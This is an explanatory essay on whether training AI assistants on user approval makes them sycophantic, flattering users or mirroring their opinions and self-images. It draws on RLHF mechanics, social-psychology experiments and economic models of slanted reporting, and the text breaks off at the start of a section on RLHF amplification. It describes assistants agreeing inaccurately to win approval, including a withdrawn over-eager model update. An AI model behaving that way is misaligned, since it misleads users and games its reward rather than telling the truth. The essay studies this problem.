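# Does optimising AI assistants for user approval make them mirror their users?

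## What it would mean for an assistant to mirror its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models (programs that produce text a piece at a time) that companies have adapted to answer questions and carry out requests. Companies do this partly by training the models on user approval, which means any signal that a person liked a response, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a return visit. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, an assistant trained on those ratings may learn to agree. It may even come to reflect each user's own opinions and self-image back to them.

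Researchers usually call this problem sycophancy, which in ordinary English means servile or insincere flattery to gain favour. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that this sense assumes a human flatterer with something to gain, so it fits language models awkwardly. Most definitions in AI research leave out motive and describe behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, traces their history through Cotra (2021), who described sycophants as people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term, and Perez and colleagues (2022), who noted that models repeat back a user's preferred answers. In the definition that became widely used, from *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, sycophancy means giving responses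 that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. A wider definition is agreeing with, validating or praising a user more than the facts or the situation warrant.

### How approval enters the training

A developer first pretrains the model by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, John McCain and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Some of that difference comes from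 instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers until it replies in question-and-answer form. The instruction-tuned model, before any training on approval, is the base policy. A policy is a model's probabilities over the responses it could give.

Then the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and the developer keeps the choices as preference data. This method is attractive because nobody has to define a good answer. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking; another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Most raters could choose between those two, even though few could state a rule for comforting people.

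The developer next fits a reward model to the choices. This separate model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes it as a probabilistic predictor of preference, meaning that the further one response's score is above another's, the more likely a person is to choose it. Once fitted, the model can score millions of responses that no person will read. Its score is still only an estimate from a finite set of comparisons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, cautions against confusing such a reward with human values. If raters tended to prefer responses that agreed with them, the reward model can learn that preference along with their others.

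The last step is optimisation. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its mathematics determines how much a small bias in the scores can change the finished model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Many also replace human raters with AI judges, which are language models that grade responses against written criteria. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that a criterion such as "supportiveness" can reward agreement.

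Developers rarely reward user approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with the company's own rules of behaviour alongside whether users like the answers. It adds that the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting behaviour.

Developers keep collecting feedback after release. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small share of its users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It has also used thumbs data as a reward in training, as it did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) mentions other possible signals, including the tone of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the following day, but optimises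 for heart emojis.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a full cycle of this kind at Meta, for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta releases a model, logs conversations, and trains other models to predict whether users will write again within ten minutes or leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The team found these signals noisy and took its main reward from the choices of trained annotators. It kept two of the predictions, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, to help select training examples for the next version. Users of that version then supply the next batch of data. Writing again is a form of engagement, which means what users do rather than how they rate a response. A user can be highly engaged with an assistant they would rate badly, for example by arguing with it for an hour.

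### Flattery and mirroring

An assistant could please its users by flattering them or by mirroring them. Flattery is praise or validation given to everyone alike, such as "great question", so it requires no information about the user. Mirroring means giving different users different answers so that each gets back their own opinion, framing or self-image, and for that the assistant needs some clue about who is asking. The clue may be in the wording of the question or in personalisation context, which is a stored profile, memory or past conversation that the assistant sees before answering.

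The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, contains a pure example of mirroring. A user asks whether the assistant prefers the current or the former president, and the document marks "I like whichever president you like!" as one of the unacceptable replies.

The most obvious form of mirroring is opinion matching, in which an assistant states a view because the user holds it. Mirroring a user's framing is less visible. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes a news article from a liberal or a conservative angle to suit the reader, without endorsing either side. An assistant can also mirror a user's self-image, and this is where mirroring differs most clearly from flattery. If a user thinks she is a hopeless writer, an assistant that flatters her will say she is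 talented, while one that mirrors her will agree that she is hopeless. Style can be mirrored too, in vocabulary, tone or sentence length, mostly without harm, and people who have an assistant draft their emails generally want them to sound like their own.

Plenty of personalisation involves no mirroring. In another example from the Model Spec, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants". If the assistant has a stored note that this user follows the San Francisco Giants, it can answer about that baseball team rather than the New York football team of the same name. The assistant uses the note to work out which team the user means, not to fit the answer to the user's beliefs.

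In a hypothetical case, a town lowers the speed limit on its main road. Over the next year, crashes there fall by a quarter, from 40 to 30. They also fall by a quarter on similar roads in neighbouring towns that kept their old limits. Two residents, Ana and Ben, each give an assistant these figures and ask whether the new limit made the road safer. Ana mentions that she campaigned for the limit, and Ben mentions that he campaigned against it.

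| Kind of reply | To Ana, who supported the limit | To Ben, who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | These figures don't show that it did, because crashes fell by the same share where the limit stayed put. One year is too short to rule out a small effect. | The same reply. |
| Flattering | What a perceptive question; few people look at the data this carefully. The accurate reply follows. | The same reply, compliment included. |
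| Mirroring | Yes. Crashes fell by a quarter in a single year, which is a real success. | No. Crashes fell just as much on roads without the new limit, so it achieved nothing. |

The mirroring reply to Ana cites a correct figure but wrongly leaves out the neighbouring towns. The reply to Ben is closer to the truth, though it overstates the case, and someone checking it alone might well accept it. Comparing the two replies reveals the mirroring. To detect it, a researcher has to keep the question the same and change the user, which a test with one user and one right answer does not do.

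### When agreement is a fault

If crashes had fallen only on the main road, "yes" would have been a reasonable answer for both Ana and Ben, and an assistant that withheld it from Ana to look independent would have served her badly. So we learn little from how often an assistant agrees with its users unless we know how often they were right.

For questions with a definite answer, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's responses into four categories, according to whether the user is right and whether the model agrees. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 6, agreeing is genuine agreement and objecting is incorrect disagreement. If the user says it is 5, agreeing is sycophantic agreement and objecting is correct disagreement. The categories apply only to questions that the model gets right when nobody has suggested an answer, because a model that cannot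 subtract is making a mistake, rather than being sycophantic, when it accepts 5.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user has expressed a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, openly or by implication; the response shifts towards it; and the shift makes the response less accurate or less critical, for instance because the model drops a caveat or builds on a premise it should have questioned. Acknowledging that a user is upset, or changing an answer in the light of new evidence, can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. Politeness and a friendly tone do not count as shifts. Unprompted flattery falls outside this test because the user has given no cue, though the wider sense of sycophancy includes it.

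Inappropriate agreement is endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy in nearly the same way. To apply their definition, they classify the user's claim before judging the reply. A claim may be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. There is usually nothing to correct in an unverifiable claim, such as a user's account of how a quarrel felt to them. They call the opposite error, strongly challenging a valid claim, inappropriate pushback. Appropriate disagreement is correcting or qualifying what the user says only when the evidence calls for it. Without that limit, an assistant could eliminate inappropriate agreement by contradicting everyone.

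Praise needs the same treatment, but the right amount depends on the recipient. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, contrast a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve an easy sum. Warm congratulations suit the child but are absurd for the engineer. They therefore measure the praise in a response, estimate how much the contribution deserves given the person's expected ability, and count only the excess, so too little praise scores zero. An assistant is right to treat these two users differently, and mirroring becomes sycophantic when the answers differ by more than the users' situations justify.

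Questions of value are harder, because crash statistics can't settle whether a town should care more about quick journeys or quiet streets. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should lay out the considerations on most moral questions without taking a side, and respect plain matters of taste (the document's example is anchovy ice cream). Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring a perspective becomes excessive is itself a normative judgement. Still, whatever the right policy on speed limits, an assistant that professes one conviction to Ana and the opposite one to Ben is misleading at least one of them about what it tells other people.

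Studies define sycophancy differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for accepting false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a personal conflict, supporting a user's politics and failing to question how a user frames a problem. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall score may fail for entirely different reasons. A finding about one of these behaviours is at best weak evidence about the others.

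### The chain of claims

The charge that approval training makes assistants mirror their users, and that this matters, runs through six claims:

1. People approve of agreement: between two answers of similar quality, they prefer the one that sides with them.
2. Feedback records this, so that ratings and comparisons reward agreement beyond what its accuracy would earn.
3. Training amplifies it, and the model agrees more than the base policy did.
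4. The assistant adapts to each user and gives people with different views different answers.
5. Users come back to the assistant because it agrees with them.
6. Their beliefs shift: they grow more confident in what they already thought, or more extreme.

Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. People might enjoy agreement in conversation but mark it down when a company pays them to judge answers carefully, in which case the preference data would show little preference for it. Even if the data did favour agreement, a reward for correctness might outweigh it. Training might teach a model to flatter everyone rather than mirror each user, since compliments could raise its ratings without any information about who is asking. Users might rate an agreeable assistant highly and then leave it for one that gets their code to run, or they might return to it every day and never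 change their minds about anything.

Return visits are also ambiguous as evidence of harm. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its assistant to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that the assistant should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friend does them good. A log of visits doesn't show whether users return for that reason.

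The later claims can also be true while the earlier ones are false. A model might learn to go along with people during pretraining, from human conversations in the training text, or shift towards a user's views because a stored profile of the user comes before the question. Such an assistant would mirror its users, but approval training would not be the cause. Tests of finished assistants cannot separate these explanations by themselves. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after approval training, or train two copies on different feedback.

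## What psychology found about liking people who agree with us

Social psychologists have tested whether people like those who agree with them since the early 1960s, mostly by asking people how much they like a stranger who shares their attitudes. They found that people like such strangers more, a result known as similarity-attraction. Other psychologists have asked whether people prefer to be praised or to be seen as they see themselves, which is relevant to the difference between flattery and mirroring.

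### The bogus stranger

Donn Byrne, a psychologist at the University of Texas, designed the standard experiment. Students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to matters such as smoking and gardening. Later the experimenter handed each of them a questionnaire that another student had supposedly completed. The experimenter had in fact made up the answers so that they agreed with the participant's own on a chosen share of the items, perhaps a quarter or three quarters. The participant then rated how much they would like the other student and enjoy working with them.

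The experimenter controls the share of agreement, and participants know almost nothing else about the stranger, so a difference in liking can be put down to the agreement. Liking turned out to rise in roughly a straight line. Byrne and Clore, in *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, fitted this formula:

Y = 6.74X + 5.06

Here X is the share of items on which the stranger agrees, from 0 to 1, and Y is liking on a scale from 2 to 14. A stranger who disagrees about everything gets about 5.1, one who agrees on half the items gets 8.4, and one who agrees about everything gets 11.8. Because the relationship is a straight line, each equal increase in agreement adds the same amount of liking.

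Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction*, combined 460 results from 313 of the studies that followed, in the laboratory and outside it. They separated actual similarity, measured by comparing two people's answers, from perceived similarity, which is how similar a participant thinks they are to the other person. The correlation with liking was .47 for actual similarity and .39 for perceived similarity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both correlations are large for social psychology.

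The figure for actual similarity depends heavily on how well people know each other. It was above .5 when participants never met the other person, .21 after an interaction of up to a few hours, and .08 in existing relationships, which is not statistically different from zero. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because friends and couples have already parted from many of the people they couldn't agree with. Perceived similarity, by contrast, predicted liking in all three settings.

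Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel (2013), in *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context*, measured both actual and perceived similarity between people who had just met. About eleven days before speed-dating sessions, 187 students described their own traits, interests and politics. Each student then had 11 or 12 four-minute dates, and after each one rated the partner's traits, how much the two seemed to have in common, and how much they liked the partner.

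Across 26 measures of actual similarity, the average association with liking was close to zero, at .005 on a standardised scale, or .02 using a second statistical method. For political conservatism, the measure closest to Byrne's attitude items, it was .04 and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The association was slightly stronger, at .05, for similarity between a student's self-ratings and their ratings of the partner. But the general feeling of having a lot in common had an association of .75 with liking.

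Liking someone can make people feel similar to them, so a link between the two doesn't show that feeling similar causes liking. Someone who has enjoyed a date, for example, may decide afterwards that the two of them have a lot in common. Only the bogus-stranger experiments set the amount of agreement in advance, and the strangers in them existed only as sets of answers.

An exchange with an AI assistant resembles those experiments in that a user who types an opinion can see at once from the reply whether the assistant agrees. In four minutes of small talk, by contrast, people may never learn what their partner thinks about taxes. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year is in a different position, perhaps closer to that of people in existing relationships, where actual similarity hardly mattered.

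### Why agreement might please

Byrne thought of agreement as a reward. Most opinions are hard to check, so it is pleasant to hear that someone else shares them, and the pleasant feeling becomes attached to that person. The rival explanation is that agreement provides information about the other person. People generally think their own opinions are sensible, so they infer that a stranger who shares them is sensible too. Bayesian probability theory can justify this inference under some conditions.

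Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, compared the two explanations across 240 laboratory studies. If agreement works as information, it should matter more when it concerns attitudes that are central to a person, because these reveal more about character, and when the information is conspicuous. Both factors affected liking, as did the proportion of agreement, and they concluded that the results largely fit the information account. The results don't rule out the reward account, though, since agreement about something one cares about could also be more rewarding.

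If people like agreement from an assistant because it suggests competence, they should care less about it once they have better evidence of competence, such as code that runs. If they simply find agreement pleasant, better evidence won't make it less pleasant.

Agreement may also please people because it suggests that the other person will like them. Condon (1977), in *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity*, used bogus strangers to argue that shared attitudes increase liking by implying this good opinion. Singh, in *Reinforcement, affect, and interpersonal attraction*, made the stranger's opinion of the participant explicit. Thirty people read about four strangers who shared all or none of their attitudes and had evaluated them either well or badly. The evaluation affected liking more than the attitudes did. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an assistant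 could gain more approval by complimenting a user than by adopting the user's opinions.

### Praise or recognition

In Hewitt's experiment, reported in *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations*, the experimenter's confederates gave each participant four evaluations, one for each combination of favourable or unfavourable and accurate or inaccurate. Participants liked the confederates more when their evaluations were favourable, and also when they were accurate. These two preferences conflict when the truth, or what a person believes to be true, is unflattering.

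Psychologists distinguish self-enhancement, the wish to be seen favourably whatever one thinks of oneself, from self-verification, the wish to be seen as one sees oneself, even when that view is negative. William Swann, who developed the theory of self-verification, argued that people rely on a stable view of themselves to predict how others will treat them and to know how to behave, so even a kind evaluation is unsettling if it contradicts that view. Both motives lead people with a high opinion of themselves to prefer praise, so researchers can tell the motives apart only by studying people with a low opinion of themselves.

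For *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), Swann, Griffin and colleagues recruited about a hundred students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large group on a test of social confidence. Each student read aloud from *The Naked Ape*, a popular book about human behaviour, while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. The experimenter then brought in an evaluation written in advance, which described the student either as socially confident and at ease with strangers or as anxious and doubtful of their social skills. The students rated its accuracy, their own mood and how much they liked the evaluator.

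| Student's self-view | Evaluation | Judged accuracy (5 to 45) | Mood (0 to 89, higher is better) | Liking for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Favourable | 32.5 | 67.1 | 12.9 |
| Positive | Unfavourable | 10.5 | 55.1 | 7.0 |
| Negative | Favourable | 20.6 | 59.9 | 12.9 |
| Negative | Unfavourable | 29.2 | 52.0 | 10.1 |

Students with negative self-views thought the unfavourable evaluation was more accurate than the favourable one, but it made them feel worse. They also preferred the evaluator who had praised them, though by a smaller margin than the confident students did. The students with negative self-views scored, on average, only two points below the middle of the scale on the confidence test, so people with very negative self-views may react more strongly than they did.

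The order of the questions also mattered. When students reported their mood straight after reading the evaluation, those who had been praised scored about 15 points higher than those who had been criticised. When they answered the questions about accuracy first, the gap shrank to 5 points. Either the few minutes' delay or the act of judging the evaluation had removed much of its effect on mood.

*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes how Swann's group went on to study time pressure directly. Participants chose whether to meet an evaluator who had praised them or one who had criticised them. When rushed, they picked the one who had praised them, whatever they thought of themselves. Given time to think, those with negative self-views picked the critic. Making participants rehearse a phone number while they chose had much the same effect as rushing them. In a related study,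 participants talked into a tape recorder as they decided. Some with negative self-views were pleased by the praise at first, then turned to the critic, who one of them said "seems to know more about me".

The proposed explanation is that people recognise praise in one step, but need a second step to judge whether it is true by comparing it with what they believe about themselves. Hixon and Swann (1993) report that only participants with attention to spare chose partners who saw them as they saw themselves. Swann (1997) writes more cautiously that participants under pressure were less inclined to choose a critical partner. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments came from a single research group and at least one had only 51 participants.

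### What the combined studies show

In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, Kwang and Swann (2010) gathered the studies that had measured people's self-views and then given them positive or negative feedback. For each study they calculated two effects. The enhancement effect is how much people in general favour the positive feedback. The verification effect is how much more people with positive self-views favour it than people with negative self-views do.

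| What the studies measured | Enhancement effect | Verification effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings, overall | .29 | .13 |
| Liking for the evaluator | .34 | .35 |
| Thoughts about the feedback, overall | .18 | .30 |
| Judged accuracy | .31 | .33 |
| Ratings of how much people wanted each kind of feedback | .41 | .27 |
| Choices of which feedback to see | .18 | .32 |
| Choices of whom to meet | .13 | .17 |
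| Quality of relationships where rejection is a real risk | .31 | .08 |
| Quality of relationships where rejection is unlikely | .05 | .19 |

In Kwang and Swann's meta-analysis, feelings followed enhancement overall, although liking for the evaluator was an exception. Enhancement and verification had almost equal effects on judged accuracy. Verification had the larger effect only when Kwang and Swann combined judged accuracy with other kinds of thought, such as whether people attributed the result to themselves. The usual summary, that feelings follow enhancement while judgements of accuracy follow verification, is therefore too strong about accuracy.

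Enhancement was stronger when people rated how much they wanted each kind of feedback, but verification was stronger when they had to choose which feedback to see. For user approval, a thumbs-up is a rating and a side-by-side comparison is a choice, so the two might favour different answers. The parallel is loose because the participants were choosing what to hear next, while a user comparing two replies has already read both.

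By Kwang and Swann's definition, a verification effect occurs when people with low self-esteem favour praise less strongly than other people do, even if they don't prefer criticism. Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues found both patterns in *Do people want to be flattered or understood* (2013). In an online experiment with Americans and Indians, participants with negative self-views judged a critical written evaluation more accurate than a flattering one. In a second experiment, students in the United States and Taiwan received numerical scores that other students had supposedly given them. The verification effect appeared again in both countries, but American students with negative self-views accepted the positive scores. So self-verification isn't peculiar to Americans, though its form depends on small details such as whether the feedback comes in words or numbers.

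Kwang and Swann also estimate that around 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. An experimenter who praises everyone and finds that most of them like it therefore learns little about whether they like praise for its own sake or because they think it is correct.

### An objection from blood pressure

The evidence on feelings comes mainly from people's own reports. In *Consistency Over Flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013) doubt that these reports capture everything. People may say success made them happy because they think it should have, or they may not notice how they reacted.

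Ayduk and colleagues ran an experiment with 82 students at Berkeley and a similar one with 69 at Harvard. Each student gave a speech in a mock job interview to two interviewers, who followed a script and either smiled, nodded and praised the speech or frowned, shook their heads and criticised it. The students' own reports strongly supported self-enhancement, since criticism made them feel worse than praise did, whatever their self-esteem.

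Among students who received criticism, those with higher self-esteem showed a larger rise in blood pressure. Observers at Berkeley, who watched the videos without sound, judged that students with high self-esteem looked more upset after criticism than after praise, while those with low self-esteem looked about the same after either. The Harvard students then made collages, which six professional artists judged for creativity. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise.

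This is good evidence that a questionnaire can miss part of the reaction, but it doesn't establish that people with low self-esteem secretly enjoy criticism. Ayduk and colleagues acknowledge that blood pressure reflects how people appraise a situation as well as how they feel about it. The effects were also modest, and for students with low self-esteem, the difference in blood pressure between praise and criticism was only marginally significant.

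The objection matters less for approval training than for psychology. Ratings are self-reports, so developers who use them are training on what users are willing to report. If an undeserved compliment raises a user's blood pressure but the user still gives it a thumbs-up, only the thumbs-up enters the preference data. The objection has more force for signals based on behaviour, such as whether the user comes back.

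### When the other party is a computer

Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth*, used a computer as the evaluator, though they were not studying computers. They told 43 women students that a new program would analyse their personalities. The computer made noises and printed some questions, but it did not analyse anything. The students then said what they wanted to learn from the supposed analysis.

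Of the five attributes they could hear about, half of the participants put their best first, and slightly more than half put their worst last. But they also chose two questions about each attribute from a list of six, where three invited good news and three invited bad news. They asked mostly for good news about their best attribute (an average of 1.3 questions out of 2) and mostly for bad news about their worst (1.25 out of 2). So the same person can want flattering answers on one subject and harsh ones on another. An assistant that tried to mirror users' self-images would need to know more than whether a user was generally confident.

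In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues began to study people's reactions to computers as a subject in its own right. They proposed that people respond socially to computers much as they do to one another, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) consider this idea still sound, with some limits, and name the use of language as one of the main triggers of these social responses.

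Nass's group produced evidence both for and against similarity-attraction. Nass and Lee (2001) gave a computer a synthetic voice that sounded either extroverted or introverted, and listeners preferred the voice that matched their own personality. Isbister and Nass (2000) used on-screen characters and found that people preferred characters whose personality was the opposite of their own, which is called complementarity. Dregger and colleagues conclude that there is support for both hypotheses, so the findings give designers little guidance.

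These experiments are weak evidence about agreement because they matched personality, which is closer to mirroring a user's style than to matching their opinions. A cheerful, talkative assistant can still disagree with its user. The trait they matched, extraversion, may also not carry over to modern systems. When Dregger and colleagues had people describe conversational agents in three experiments with 395 participants, extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension, although agreeableness partly did.

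In a study of flattery by Fogg and Nass (1997), people played a guessing game with a computer that praised some of them and gave others neutral feedback. The experimenters told some of the praised players beforehand that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing. Those players still felt better and thought more highly of the computer than players who received neutral feedback, and they reacted much like players who believed the praise was sincere.

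Even so, research on pairs of people leaves several questions about software open. Byrne's participants believed that the stranger had answered the questionnaire without knowing their views, so the agreement looked like an independent judgement. An assistant has usually read the user's opinion before it replies. Users who realise this should discount its agreement if agreement pleases people because it is evidence of good judgement. But if agreement is simply pleasant, they may enjoy it anyway, as Fogg and Nass's players enjoyed praise they knew was empty.

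Another difference is that an assistant will not leave its user. Kwang and Swann found that people favoured praise from a partner who might leave them, and favoured recognition in secure marriages. Without the risk of rejection, users might be more willing to hear unflattering truths from an assistant, or they might not care what it thinks of them. The human studies also measured how much people liked a person, whereas users usually rate an answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, and may not mind if the assistant disagrees with them about other things.

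### What the three motives predict for an assistant

Suppose the user from the earlier example, who thinks she is a hopeless writer, shows an assistant a short story and mentions that she can't stand novels written in the present tense. If similarity-attraction determines her rating, she will favour an assistant that also dislikes the present tense. If self-enhancement does, she will favour one that says the story shows talent. If self-verification does, she will favour one that agrees the story is clumsy.

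Training an assistant to satisfy users' self-enhancement motive would produce flattery, while training it to satisfy either of the other two motives would produce mirroring. Most users think fairly well of themselves, so self-enhancement and self-verification both lead them to favour praise. A developer could therefore train an assistant to flatter everyone, and the minority who find the praise false would barely lower its average rating.

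A quick rating is likely to capture self-enhancement best. A user who taps a thumbs-up a few seconds after reading a reply is much like Swann's hurried participants, who accepted praise before comparing it with their beliefs about themselves. Users should also quickly notice when a reply agrees with an opinion they have just typed, although the rushed experiments tested praise, not shared attitudes.

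Paid annotators have more time, but they often judge replies to somebody else's prompt. When they compare two replies about a stranger's short story, neither reply compliments them or confirms their view of themselves. Their opinions about politics and novels could still lead them to favour replies that match those opinions, and the assistant would then learn the annotators' opinions rather than each user's.

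Self-verification takes longer to show. Ashokkumar and Swann describe studies in which people who were dating preferred partners who admired them, even if they had a low opinion of themselves, while married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them. If something similar happens with assistants, some users will give a flattering reply a thumbs-up but gradually stop coming back.

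## Why rewarding approval can produce agreement: the formal arguments

People may like agreement partly because they take it as a sign of the other party's good judgement. Economists have worked out when that inference is rational, and their models show how a user who wants only the truth can still approve more of answers that agree with her. Other theorists have calculated when RLHF on such approval makes an assistant agree more often.

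### Agreement as evidence of quality

Suppose that Ana, who campaigned for the lower speed limit in the earlier example, is 80% sure that it made the road safer. She puts the question to a source she knows nothing about. Half of all such sources are always right, and the other half guess at random. By her own estimate, a good source will say yes with a probability of 80%, whereas a guesser will say yes half the time. If she hears yes, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the source is good at

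0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%

If she hears no, the chance is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 29%

Ana initially gave the source a 50% chance of being competent, so agreement has raised her opinion of it and disagreement has lowered it, even though she takes no pleasure in hearing that she was right. Ben, who thinks there is only a 20% chance that the limit worked, gives the source a 29% chance of being competent after a yes and 62% after a no. If both of them rate answers by how competent the source seems, both will give higher ratings to agreement. Only someone who thought the limit was equally likely to have worked or failed would have no reason to prefer one answer.

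In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) built a theory of slanted news on this inference. A newspaper in their model is either high quality or normal. A high-quality newspaper always knows and reports the truth, while a normal one has evidence that is usually right but sometimes misleading. Readers care only about the truth but can't observe quality directly, and the newspaper profits when they think well of it.

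Suppose a normal newspaper's evidence is right 90% of the time and its readers all think like Ana. They expect a high-quality newspaper to say yes 80% of the time and an honest normal one to say yes 74% of the time, so printing no makes a newspaper seem slightly less likely to be high-quality. If readers never learn the truth, the normal newspaper prints yes in 23% of the cases where its evidence points to no. It then prints yes 80% of the time overall, and readers can no longer tell it from a high-quality one. In that case, when readers are wrong, the newspaper tells them so 69% of the time instead of 90%. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this kind of slant can leave everyone worse off, including the newspaper.

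The same pressure can apply even if an assistant doesn't care about its reputation. If users' ratings depend on how competent an answer seems, training on those ratings rewards the slant directly.

This inference is hard to distinguish from a simple taste for agreement, as in the studies of similarity-attraction. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) found that people were more convinced by studies of the death penalty when the results supported their own view. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that this finding fits rational inference as well as it fits a taste for agreement, though many psychologists take it as evidence of the taste.

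The pressure to agree weakens when people can check the answer. If Ana later learns the truth, a source that answered correctly has a 67% chance of being good, whichever side it took, and one that answered wrongly must be a guesser. In the full model, slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and beyond a certain point it disappears. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite weather forecasts, noting that it rains about 20% of the time when the forecast chance is 20%. They also found no overall favouritism towards the two New York teams in the football predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000. Both cases fit the theory, though people also have practical reasons to want an accurate weather forecast. The theory implies that assistants face more pressure to agree with users about tax policy than about code, which users can check by running it.

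The inference also requires the source to have formed its answer independently of Ana's opinion. If the bad sources repeat her opinion back to her instead of guessing, a yes lowers the chance that the source is good to 44%, and a no means that it is certainly good. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers allow for slanted answers, which is why the newspaper never slants all its reports, but real users may not make that allowance.

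### When answers are estimates

Gentzkow and Shapiro's result depends on the question having only two possible answers. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider answers that are estimates, such as how much weight people lose on a diet. A well-informed source relies on its evidence and often gives an estimate far from what the user expected, while a poorly informed one stays close to what everyone already believed. A company that wants its model to look better informed than it is should therefore have it exaggerate how far its estimate is from the user's expectation. Suppose the user expects a loss of 5 kg and the model's own best estimate is 6 kg. With Cheng and Reshidi's illustrative values, the answer that serves the company best is 6.8 kg if users never check, and 6.2 kg if they check a quarter of all answers at random.

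Sycophancy here means giving an answer that is closer to the user's expectation than the model's own estimate is. It appears when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. Checks tend to expose a weak model, so the company gains by keeping answers close to what users expect. In the same illustration, if the chance of a check rises from zero to a quarter as answers become more surprising, the best policy moves about 85% of answers closer to the user's view.

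Nothing in this model rewards agreement, so removing approval from the training would leave the incentive for sycophancy in place. But that incentive exists only if the company tunes its AI to look as reliable as it advertises. Cheng and Reshidi prove what such a company would do but don't show that any company does it. They also find that the sycophancy fades when the AI is nearly as good as advertised.

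### Judged by someone else's opinion

A person who can't check an answer may compare it with what they already think. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that when a firm rewards workers on their supervisor's subjective judgement, they have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model using a boss who needs to know a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can get a better one with effort. Nobody will learn the true number, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

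If the employee has no idea what the boss's estimate is, the scheme works rather well. The boss's errors are random, so the employee's best guess at what the boss thinks is the same as his best guess at the truth. Once he gets a hint of the boss's opinion, he earns more by moving his report towards it. If he knows the opinion exactly, he can repeat it and skip the work. AI assistants are often in this position because users state their opinions in their questions.

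A post on Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes-men make their opinions plain, whereas the boss in the model should hide them until the employee has reported. The post suggests that real bosses may want visible agreement to impress their own superiors. Users probably reveal their opinions simply because it is difficult to explain a problem without doing so. Still, a user who wants an independent answer can ask before stating a view.

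Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to get honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty. If they are right, conformity comes from a particular way of paying people, and rewards based on human judgement don't have to produce it.

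### From choices to behaviour

In RLHF, a preference for agreement reaches the assistant through a reward model and an optimisation step. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how these steps affect that preference.

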